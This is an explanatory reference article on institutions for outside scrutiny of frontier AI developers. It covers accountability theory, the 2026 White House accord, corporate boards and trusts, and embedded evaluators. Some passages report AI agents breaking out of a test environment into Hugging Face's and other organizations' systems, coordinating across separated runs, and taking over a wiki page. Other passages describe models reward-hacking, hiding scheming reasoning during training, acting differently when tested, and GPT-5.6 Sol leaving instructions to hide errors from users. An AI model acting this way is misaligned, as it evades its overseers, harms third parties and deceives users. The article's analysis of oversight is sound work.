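# Who can contest AI companies' authority over the technology's future: institutions for outside scrutiny of frontier developers

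## What authority AI companies have over the future, and what contesting it requires

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. There are only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because few others can afford the computing power. These companies sell access to their models and publish predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, by what year, and what this will mean for work, science or security. Investors, ministers and rival companies base plans on these predictions.

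A projected future is a company's account of what AI will become. It is partly a prediction and partly a plan, because a company that describes the AI of 2028 also chooses what to train until then. A company has authority over the future to the extent that other people believe its projected future, fund it and act on it.

People disagree about who else should have a say. Some would leave the decisions to the companies and trust their internal policies. Others want independent evaluators working inside the companies, or compulsory outside review with the power to stop a decision. Others would rely on legislatures, regulators and courts, and some think the public and the groups AI affects most should be able to object in their own right. The companies do not defend a monopoly on these decisions, at least in print. Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, write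 in *Built for broad benefit* that the leading developers should not shape the future by themselves.

The dispute is about whether a particular model is safe to train, use or release, and also about what anyone should build in the first place, how fast, and for whom. These questions are easy to confuse, but an inspector could pass every model a company makes without addressing the company's choice of direction.

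### Where the authority comes from

AI companies draw their authority over the technology's future from private knowledge of unreleased systems, money and computing power, the power to define the goals, and forecasts that other people act on.

A developer works with a model for weeks or months before outsiders can use it, and sees it do jobs that no public test covers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post of September 6, 2026, reports a figure that nobody outside the company could have measured: by mid-August, its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, here mostly writing and running code) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labor in the research organization.

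Private knowledge also shapes decisions about who can use a system. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model and offered a preview to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, grants that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that one private firm made such a consequential decision alone, without public deliberation or accountability to anyone. Anyone outside the partner group who wanted to dispute the decision, from either side, had to do so without having used the model.

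Companies need money and computing power to turn a plan into a product, and the amounts required keep most would-be rivals out. Stanger puts the largest cloud companies' expected spending on new infrastructure in 2026 at about $700 billion, and notes that one developer has promised $250 billion of future purchases to a single cloud provider. The Information, a technology news outlet, estimates that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites that estimate to explain why investors will not let the companies slow down.

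The same money affects who can check the companies' work. Industry released 51 major machine-learning models in 2023 and academia released 15, according to figures in Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*. University researchers rent computing from the same large companies, which can therefore influence what the researchers study through discounts and career incentives. Stanger once thought universities were the obvious overseers of AI, but she now rules them out for this reason.

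The power to define goals is easiest to see with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the stated aim of several developers. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman, asked on a livestream in October 2025 when AGI would happen, gave dates for an AI "research intern" and an autonomous AI researcher. By June 2026 OpenAI's plan was to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which reads more like a product than a threshold. The company decides each time what the term covers, and therefore what would count as achieving AGI, even if one idea may lie behind all three uses.

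AI companies also draw authority from their forecasts and from the standing of the people who make them. Oxford Political Review uses the term "narrative power" for the ability to set the language of a debate and shape what researchers produce. It argues that governments treat the heads of AI companies as impartial experts even though they are selling the technology they advise on. In September 2024 the White House held a roundtable on AI infrastructure with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS and Nvidia, but no one from academia or civil society. A year earlier, 13 of the 22 reported guests at a closed Senate meeting on how to regulate AI were technology chief executives. Guest lists are fairly weak evidence, since they show whom officials wanted to hear but not whom they believed. There is stronger evidence from a 2023 hearing, where Senator John Kennedy asked Altman to tell the senators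 what rules to implement.

None of this gives any one company control of the outcome, and the authority belongs more to the companies as a group than to each of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that each developer can slow only its own work, so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise.

AI companies seem to have the best evidence about what their systems can do, so it would be odd for a government to ignore their predictions. But the futures they project are also partly plans, and knowing what a model can do gives nobody a special right to decide what is worth building. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly distinguishes how well a system performs from whether its authority is legitimate, meaning that the people living under it widely believe that someone exercises that authority rightfully. Abiri's precedent is social media, where platforms greatly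 widened access to speech but many people still denied that a few firms had any right to set the terms.

### How a forecast can help make itself true

Two ideas from the social study of science and technology explain why a projected future can matter long before anyone knows whether it is accurate.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in *Containing the Atom* (2009), a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They used it to mean a shared picture of social life and social order that a nation's scientific and technological projects reflect. American institutions pictured nuclear power as a dangerous technology that a responsible state had to contain, while in South Korea it stood for national development. Their 2015 collection, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, extends the idea beyond national governments to companies and other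 groups. Jasanoff adds there that a vision may begin with one person or a small group but becomes an imaginary only once a wider community adopts it, a condition that matters for AI.

By that standard, a company's blog post is only a candidate for an imaginary until legislatures, newspapers, investors and customers take it up. Altman and Pachocki's plan is one example. It opens with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, bringing light at night, radio, and pumps in place of hauled water. The comparison describes a social order as well as a technology. The benefits spread unevenly and then widely, and the main political question is access. A comparison with nuclear power would raise other questions, such as how to contain the technology and who may own the material. Checking the facts about electrification would not settle which comparison is the better guide, so anyone challenging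 an imaginary has to offer a different picture and find people who will adopt it.

The sociology of expectations studies how forecasts affect the present. Harro van Lente's *Promising Technology* (1993) is usually considered its founding work, and *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, surveys the field. An engineer or a company promises that something will be possible. If enough people accept the promise, it becomes an agenda and then a requirement. Funders ask applicants how they will contribute, suppliers tool up, and rivals fear falling behind. Resources move toward the promised technology, which makes it more likely to be realized.

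Moore's law is a familiar case. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the pace to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to plan around this pace, each assuming that the others would keep to it, and that assumption helped sustain it. This differs a little from the self-fulfilling prophecy that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948, which starts from a false belief (a sound bank fails because depositors think it is failing). An expectation about technology need not be true or false at the start. It can also fail, and this literature covers disappointed promises as much as fulfilled ones.

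OpenAI's spending fits the pattern. In the written summary of his October 2025 livestream, Altman said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing, at a total cost of roughly $1.4 trillion over the years, and was comfortable with this because of the growth it expected in capability and revenue. The expected capability justified the spending, which buys computing power that makes that capability more likely. Nobody has shown how much of AI's progress, if any, results from this loop. More computing power will achieve little if the methods stop working, and Altman acknowledged the possibility of failure: "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports.

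The timing of an objection matters because data centers stay built, and changing course is much more expensive after the money has been spent. Outsiders can also try to score a developer's forecasts, but a good record is ambiguous evidence of foresight when the forecaster helped bring about the result.

### Accountability and contestability

People often call for AI companies to be accountable without saying to whom. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliamentary committee, a court, an auditor or a professional board.

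The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a long and candid report about its own work has explained itself, but readers cannot compel it to answer further questions, and nothing has to happen if they are unconvinced. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish answerability from accountability. A written record of who decided what provides answerability, while accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to correction, institutional change or a sanction.

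Bovens's definition of accountability begins with the actor and does not specify who can initiate the process. A company might answer fully to its shareholders and to no one else. The concept of contestability addresses who can challenge those in power. In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl used "contestation" for the degree to which people in office face real opposition. The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the idea to the time between elections, arguing that citizens should be able to use courts, ombudsmen and similar institutions to challenge decisions that do not track their common interests.

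Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply both ideas to AI companies. They call an arrangement contestable if it allows public challenge and responds to it. The challengers they have in mind are individuals and groups outside the company who are affected by its products, depend on them, or have some other interest in them. The paper sets out three conditions for contestability.

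The first requirement is a capacity to organize. Existing procedures mostly serve individual complainants, such as a user appealing the deletion of a post. Someone worried about a harm spread thinly across millions of people has few options. Class actions need a clear cause of action and proof of who caused what, some courts require a concrete injury before they will hear a case, and the low prospect of damages deters lawyers. Groups can pool money and expertise, so Cohen and Suzor want formal routes for groups, with access based on published criteria rather than a company's invitation.

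Their second condition, separation of powers, means that the body that makes decisions should not be the only one that checks them. They recommend several partly independent checkers who also check one another, since a single overseer with a veto has little reason to explain itself. They cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a warning. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company was responsible for its mission and had formal authority over the business. It dismissed Altman without giving clear and specific reasons, then yielded to pressure from investors and staff.

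Cohen and Suzor's third condition is independent information. If a company is the only source of information about what its systems do, outsiders may have channels for complaint but lack the evidence to use them. Cohen and Suzor concede that some reliance on self-reporting is unavoidable, since financial auditors and bank supervisors also depend on internal records. They propose auditors free of conflicting business, public systems for reporting incidents, and something like a freedom-of-information right against companies.

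Checks slow decisions down, and organized minorities can capture an open process, as Cohen and Suzor acknowledge with examples from participatory projects in Madrid and Taiwan. They do not want every decision open to everyone. But they argue that the public interest has no settled meaning, so any body that claims to have found it, including a well-meaning company, needs someone who can point out what it has missed.

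### Five questions

These definitions reduce to five questions that one can put to any arrangement for outside scrutiny.

1. Who may object?
2. What can they find out?
3. Which decisions are open to objection?
4. Who hears the objection?
5. What must follow?

The list is this reference's own summary of the work above. The capacity to organize bears on who may object, while independent information and Bovens's duty to explain bear on what objectors can find out. Bovens's forum and the separation of powers both bear on who hears objections, because a group made up of the people who made the decision hardly counts as a forum. The last question comes from Bovens's consequences, and its answers range from a reasoned reply to "stop authority", the power to prevent or halt a training run, a release or a company's internal use of a model. Abiri's version of contestation (accessible challenge, impartial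 review and effective redress) overlaps with much of the list.

The question of which decisions are open comes from a criticism of public consultation. Anthropic has asked 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has run citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor point out that the company sets the agenda in such exercises. They also cite interviews with practitioners indicating that the public is brought in for quick, narrow consultations and seldom helps choose which problem to work on. An arrangement can do well on the other four questions and still give the public no say over the direction and pace of AI development.

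### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of the scrutiny of frontier developers since the summer of 2026 responds to a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body established by the UN General Assembly, published an account on September 21, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize. According to their summary, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July, communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance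 until an audit in July.

OpenAI says that on July 20 it shut down the service that ran its training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while some other research continued. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident offered no assurance about more capable systems. Outside investigators also examined the agents' conduct, and their work has become a test case for evaluation from inside a company.

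The incident was a failure of containment, and it made questions about whether models are safe more pressing. It did much less to prompt questions about the direction of AI development. In September, OpenAI's best-known target still had the same date as before the summer.

### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

That target dates from the livestream of October 28, 2025, when Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, explained the latter as a system able to handle entire research projects autonomously. Altman's written summary gave the second date as March 2028.

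OpenAI then changed its wording. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research "in tandem" with its own researchers, and that automating everything would be dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) interpreted this as a retreat. On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it now described as working under human supervision. It followed up later that autumn with its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which includes data into October. In it, the company asks readers not to take its figures as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of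 its own successors.

Anyone can publish an article objecting to this target, but neither the June plan nor the September post mentions a procedure for outsiders to lodge an objection. The September post says that "people still set our research priorities", meaning people at OpenAI. The groups with proven leverage are employees and investors, who brought Altman back in 2023.

Outsiders can find out a fair amount, but all of the measurements come from OpenAI. The September post defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Altman's October 2025 summary had given a date and a quantity of hardware for the goal, but no test. OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier that judged the outcomes of researchers' tasks, and it left uncertain cases out of its graphs. The longest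 tasks for which the September post gives a figure were four to eight hours long, and more than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention. In the follow-up, the estimated share of such tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

None of that contradicts the announcement, since the definition allows for human direction, but it does mean that nobody outside the company could have said in advance what result would count as missing the goal. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) specified that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics, and rightly called the disclosure unusually granular. OpenAI volunteered it, described its methods as preliminary, and warned that the pace of progress would probably not match its measures of activity. The follow-up also drew on a survey of 101 members of the research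 staff, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The report adds that specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that such figures do not independently establish faster scientific progress. Voluntary disclosure is also incomplete. Kahn reports that evidence emerged in the same week of a separate incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki page.

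OpenAI invites public debate about risks, safeguards and the likely course of the technology, but the company still sets the target itself, its date and the computing power behind it. Control over computing power matters because a company can shift it from a restricted model to others. OpenAI reported in its September post that on August 7 it placed extra security restrictions on its newest model, Astra, because of early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the drop, leaving the total nearly unchanged. OpenAI itself concludes that discussions of pace should extend to where restricted computing power goes next, a decision in which an outside reviewer with authority only over individual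 models would have no say.

No forum has a duty to hear objections to the target. The company and journalists can hear them, but neither has to. Altman and Pachocki propose an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. In a separate essay that Kahn describes, Pachocki wants auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the safety frameworks that developers now adopt voluntarily. These would be real forums, but as Kahn describes the proposal, they would judge whether a developer meets safety standards. A company could meet every standard and still aim to automate its own research.

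AI companies also don't have to act on objections. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development when it finds an unacceptable safety risk, and the July pause shows that it can. But OpenAI itself has to find the risk, and a break-in triggered the pause rather than an objection. The one visible change to the target, the softer wording of June 2026, came without an explanation, and The Decoder left open whether the reasons were technical or social. A critic who objected to the original version in 2025 could not tell whether the objection had any influence.

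## The view that companies can govern themselves under competition

The Trump administration and several heads of AI companies see little need for a formal procedure for outsiders to object to a developer's plans. Customers can refuse a product, rivals can offer a better one, and courts can award damages. On this view, these pressures restrain a developer better than an official with a veto would.

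### The case for leaving the companies in charge

After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its work, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a post of September 15, 2026, that competing companies can govern themselves. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Zuckerberg also pointed to legal liability, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). His example was Meta's Muse, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking any competitor to do the same. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells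 most of the chips, made a similar argument that day. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

One argument for self-governance is that the people who train a model know it best. The Hugging Face incident counts against this argument, because OpenAI's engineers were slow to understand what was happening. But an outside regulator would probably have known even less.

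An official with the power to stop a dangerous release can also delay a useful one, and Zuckerberg thinks the government can get most of the security benefit without that power. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes that developers give the government intermediate versions of their models during training, so that government engineers can find and patch weak points in critical systems early. The government could review these versions, but he does not propose letting it refuse a release.

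Foreign competition makes delay even riskier. Business Standard explains Trump's rejection of a slowdown by quoting his remark that "whoever wins AI wins." Griffin and Wagner note in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Zuckerberg worries heavy-handed rules would make the United States lose ground to China. He does accept some use of state power, since he supports American controls on chip exports.

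He is wary of what governments might do with AI, though, and his essay lists tyranny and surveillance among the risks. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he suggests, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. By the same reasoning, an agency that decided who may build the most capable systems would hold the concentrated power he fears. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warns that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

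Zuckerberg also argues in his essay that people want different things from life, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone, and the best course is to give each person a capable AI and let them direct it. Meta says it devotes a large majority of its computing power to serving people rather than racing toward AI that improves itself. If so, its plan differs from OpenAI's, which is to build an automated researcher, and a customer, investor or engineer who dislikes one company's plan can go to the other.

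This argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, but it does not adequately cover harm to bystanders. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in. An agent can also do what its user wants in a way that harms someone else, and that user has no reason to switch providers. Liability covers some of these cases, if the victim can identify the cause and prove it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a matter of who holds power, when the more urgent problem is whether anyone can control the systems at all. If nobody can, giving everyone a system would not balance power.

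The Muse delay is only modest evidence, since it rests on Meta's own account and shows little about what a company would do if a delay meant losing the lead. Amodei also disputes how much would be lost by slowing down. He said companies are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that today's technology could provide, so they would have more to gain from it even if all progress froze.

Some people object to the whole direction. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit campaigning on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and that governments should facilitate a pause. If he refused to use Meta's products, Meta could not tell his refusal from a lack of interest.

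### Open-weight models as a way to pursue a different future

A model's weights are the numerical values it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, examine it and retrain it for another purpose. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed a public letter asking American lawmakers not to restrict these open models prematurely. According to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, they wrote that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can study open ones and repair their faults.

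Hugging Face said that week that it had defended itself against an attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the closed models restricted cybersecurity work. The closed models' developers had decided which uses were acceptable, and Hugging Face could get around that decision only because someone else had published an alternative.

Open weights give outsiders independence because a university or a foreign ministry can adapt a published model to its own ends and keep using it after the developer changes its plans. The alternatives do not appear weak, either. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power* reports that leading Chinese models had come close to the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the time of the dispute.

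However, this independence depends on the developer being willing to keep publishing. The Indian Express' *Mark Zuckerberg slams centralisation of AI power, challenges OpenAI-Anthropic approach* recounts how Meta made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models, then fell behind and released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. In August Meta published a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and promised a version of Spark. But users can only change Glimmer, not reproduce it, because, as Griffin and Wagner note, they do not get everything that went into making it.

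Open weights also help only some objectors. They let someone who wants AI for a neglected language or a rare disease start work, but they don't help someone who thinks development is too fast. That person may be worse off, because nobody can recall published weights or make sure that users keep the safeguards. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei denied wanting to ban open-weight models and asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

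### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed a one-page document that comes close to an official statement of this position. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

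1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
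4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The arrangement resembles financial control in a large company, where managers run the checks, internal auditors test them, an outside firm tests them again, and a committee of directors reads the results. It is better than a developer assessing its own work, although the outside auditor judges only the controls.

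The accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard points out. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. One of her examples is an evaluator that reviews controls it helped design, which the accord does not rule out. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai's firm sells assurance services and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these questions open.

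The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company has no duty to publish anything. There is no penalty for breaking the accord's commitments, though the text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports, "almost like a constitution". Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry standards. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

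The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Such coordination weakens the competition that the theory relies on to discipline companies, but without it, no company can slow the others. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

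On December 3 the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates for implementation. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates from a White House statement. By December 31 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies would have minimum standards for those controls, and each would "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for the audits themselves, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). That at least addresses Desai's complaint, although the industry would lead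 the writing of rules for its own auditors.

### Boards, benefit corporations and trusts

The board committee is the top layer of the accord, so the accord depends heavily on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes through a special class of shares, enough to decide who sits on the board and therefore who can serve on an independent committee. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to tie their boards to a purpose other than satisfying shareholders.

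OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in control, with a duty to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. In October 2025 it replaced the subsidiary with a new company, OpenAI Group, and removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, while Microsoft held about 27% and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the change. But the two boards had nearly the same members at the start, so the Foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves.

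OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This protects directors who give up some profit for the mission, but it does little for outsiders, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Even they need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but the law requires it to send the report only to shareholders. A company can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI, which had a similar form under Nevada law, did in 2024. The public learned of this from CNBC the following year.

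In 2023 Anthropic added a further body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and Anthropic planned for that number to grow in stages to a majority of the board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company.

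The rules for amending the trust matter as much as the appointments. Anthropic and the trustees can change many of its terms by agreement. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic did not specify how large in its 2023 announcement. Without this override, trustees who pick their own successors would answer to nobody, but it also lets shareholders, if enough of them agree, remove a restraint that exists partly to limit their own power.

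### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Within three days, it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

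This does not prove that a company will override its safety board, though people often treat it as proof. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events, and OpenAI's summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board had acted within its discretion, according to the summary. OpenAI did not publish the full report. The directors also handled the matter badly, and might have kept more staff on their side if they had explained themselves.

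The episode is much better evidence about formal power. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last. They also may not have been well informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The structures of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust don't solve this problem. Each body can choose directors, who can dismiss a chief executive, but the directors can't make staff stay or investors keep investing. OpenAI's enormous computing commitments since then have probably made it more dependent on investors.

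### What investors and employees can do

Microsoft had leverage in 2023 partly because OpenAI ran on its computers. The employees had financial reasons to want the company intact, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion. Both groups used their leverage to restore the management and its plans. Investors could in principle demand more caution, for instance after an expensive accident, but those who have paid for rapid growth have an obvious reason to want that growth.

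Employees have sometimes changed what a company builds. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's policy for several years, but the company remained free to reverse it, and in February 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge.

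The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier*, of July 2026, addressed the speed of development, which the accord does not cover. The letter's effect is hard to determine. In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Mathur reports that Altman and others supported parts of his proposal, though neither Zuckerberg nor Huang was persuaded. But by then the summer's break-ins had given executives their own reasons to support pacing.

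Staff who want a slowdown also have a weaker threat than staff had in 2023. Leaving for a rival would speed up the rival, and if they leave the industry, their employer may find it easier to replace them as AI agents do more of the research. Some have more influence by speaking publicly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that momentum for regulation built after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His influence came through politics, the route that believers in self-government hope to avoid. How freely others can follow him depends partly on whistleblower protections.

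### The five questions

| | Customers and rivals | The accord | Boards and trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object? | Anyone who can buy elsewhere or build an alternative | The internal team and an auditor the company hires | Directors, trustees and large shareholders |
| What can they find out? | What the company publishes and how the product behaves | What the company shows its auditor | Potentially everything, if managers tell them |
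| Which decisions are open? | Products on sale | Whether safety controls work | Any company decision, including what to build |
| Who hears the objection? | Management | A committee of the company's own board | The board |
| What must follow? | Nothing, although lost sales hurt | The company should fix the problem, with no penalty if it doesn't | Directors can replace the chief executive, if staff and investors accept it |

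Only boards and trusts can formally challenge both a company's direction and its safety, and outsiders have no right to bring matters before them. Customers are the largest group of objectors but know the least. The accord's auditor may learn a great deal about a model but has no mandate to discuss whether it was worth building.

A believer in competition could reply that these questions favor committees. Early computer hobbyists never got a hearing at IBM, but they changed the industry by building something else. This is a fair point about products, and open-weight models make it stronger. It works less well for decisions that affect people whatever they buy, such as how fast to automate AI research, because a competitor can't slow OpenAI down by offering people a different assistant.

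## The view that independent evaluators should work inside the companies

Under the White House accord, an outside auditor judges a company's safety controls from what the company shows it. Supporters of embedded evaluators want to go further and have outside assessors work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, records or staff. They argue that nobody can usefully object to what they can't see, and that experts who read the logs, question the engineers and publish their findings would give boards, journalists and legislators evidence that doesn't come from the company. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let embedded evaluators in.

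### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an online interface. The developer gives them access, usually shortly before release, and they send the model tasks and score its responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such assessments confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about critical safety capabilities.

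Companies sometimes give evaluators fairly generous access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. In return, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Many evaluators get less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outsiders often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

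More time with the finished model would help only partly, because some problems arise earlier. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of completing the task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes how warning signs can appear partway through training and then vanish. A model may at first reason openly about working against its instructions and later learn to word this reasoning innocently or leave it out, so someone who tests only the released version would see nothing wrong.

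During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. This matters because models may behave differently when they know that someone is testing them, as OpenAI found in joint work with Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes that work and also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI published this itself, so its researchers clearly do look for such behavior, but an outsider with only the final model would probably not have found it. Apollo Research concludes that tests of the final version won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

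Outside evaluators also can't see how a company uses its models internally. Developers use their most capable models, some of which they never release, to write code, run experiments and help train other models. How dangerous this is depends on what the models can access and who is monitoring them, and evaluators can't learn either through an interface to the model.

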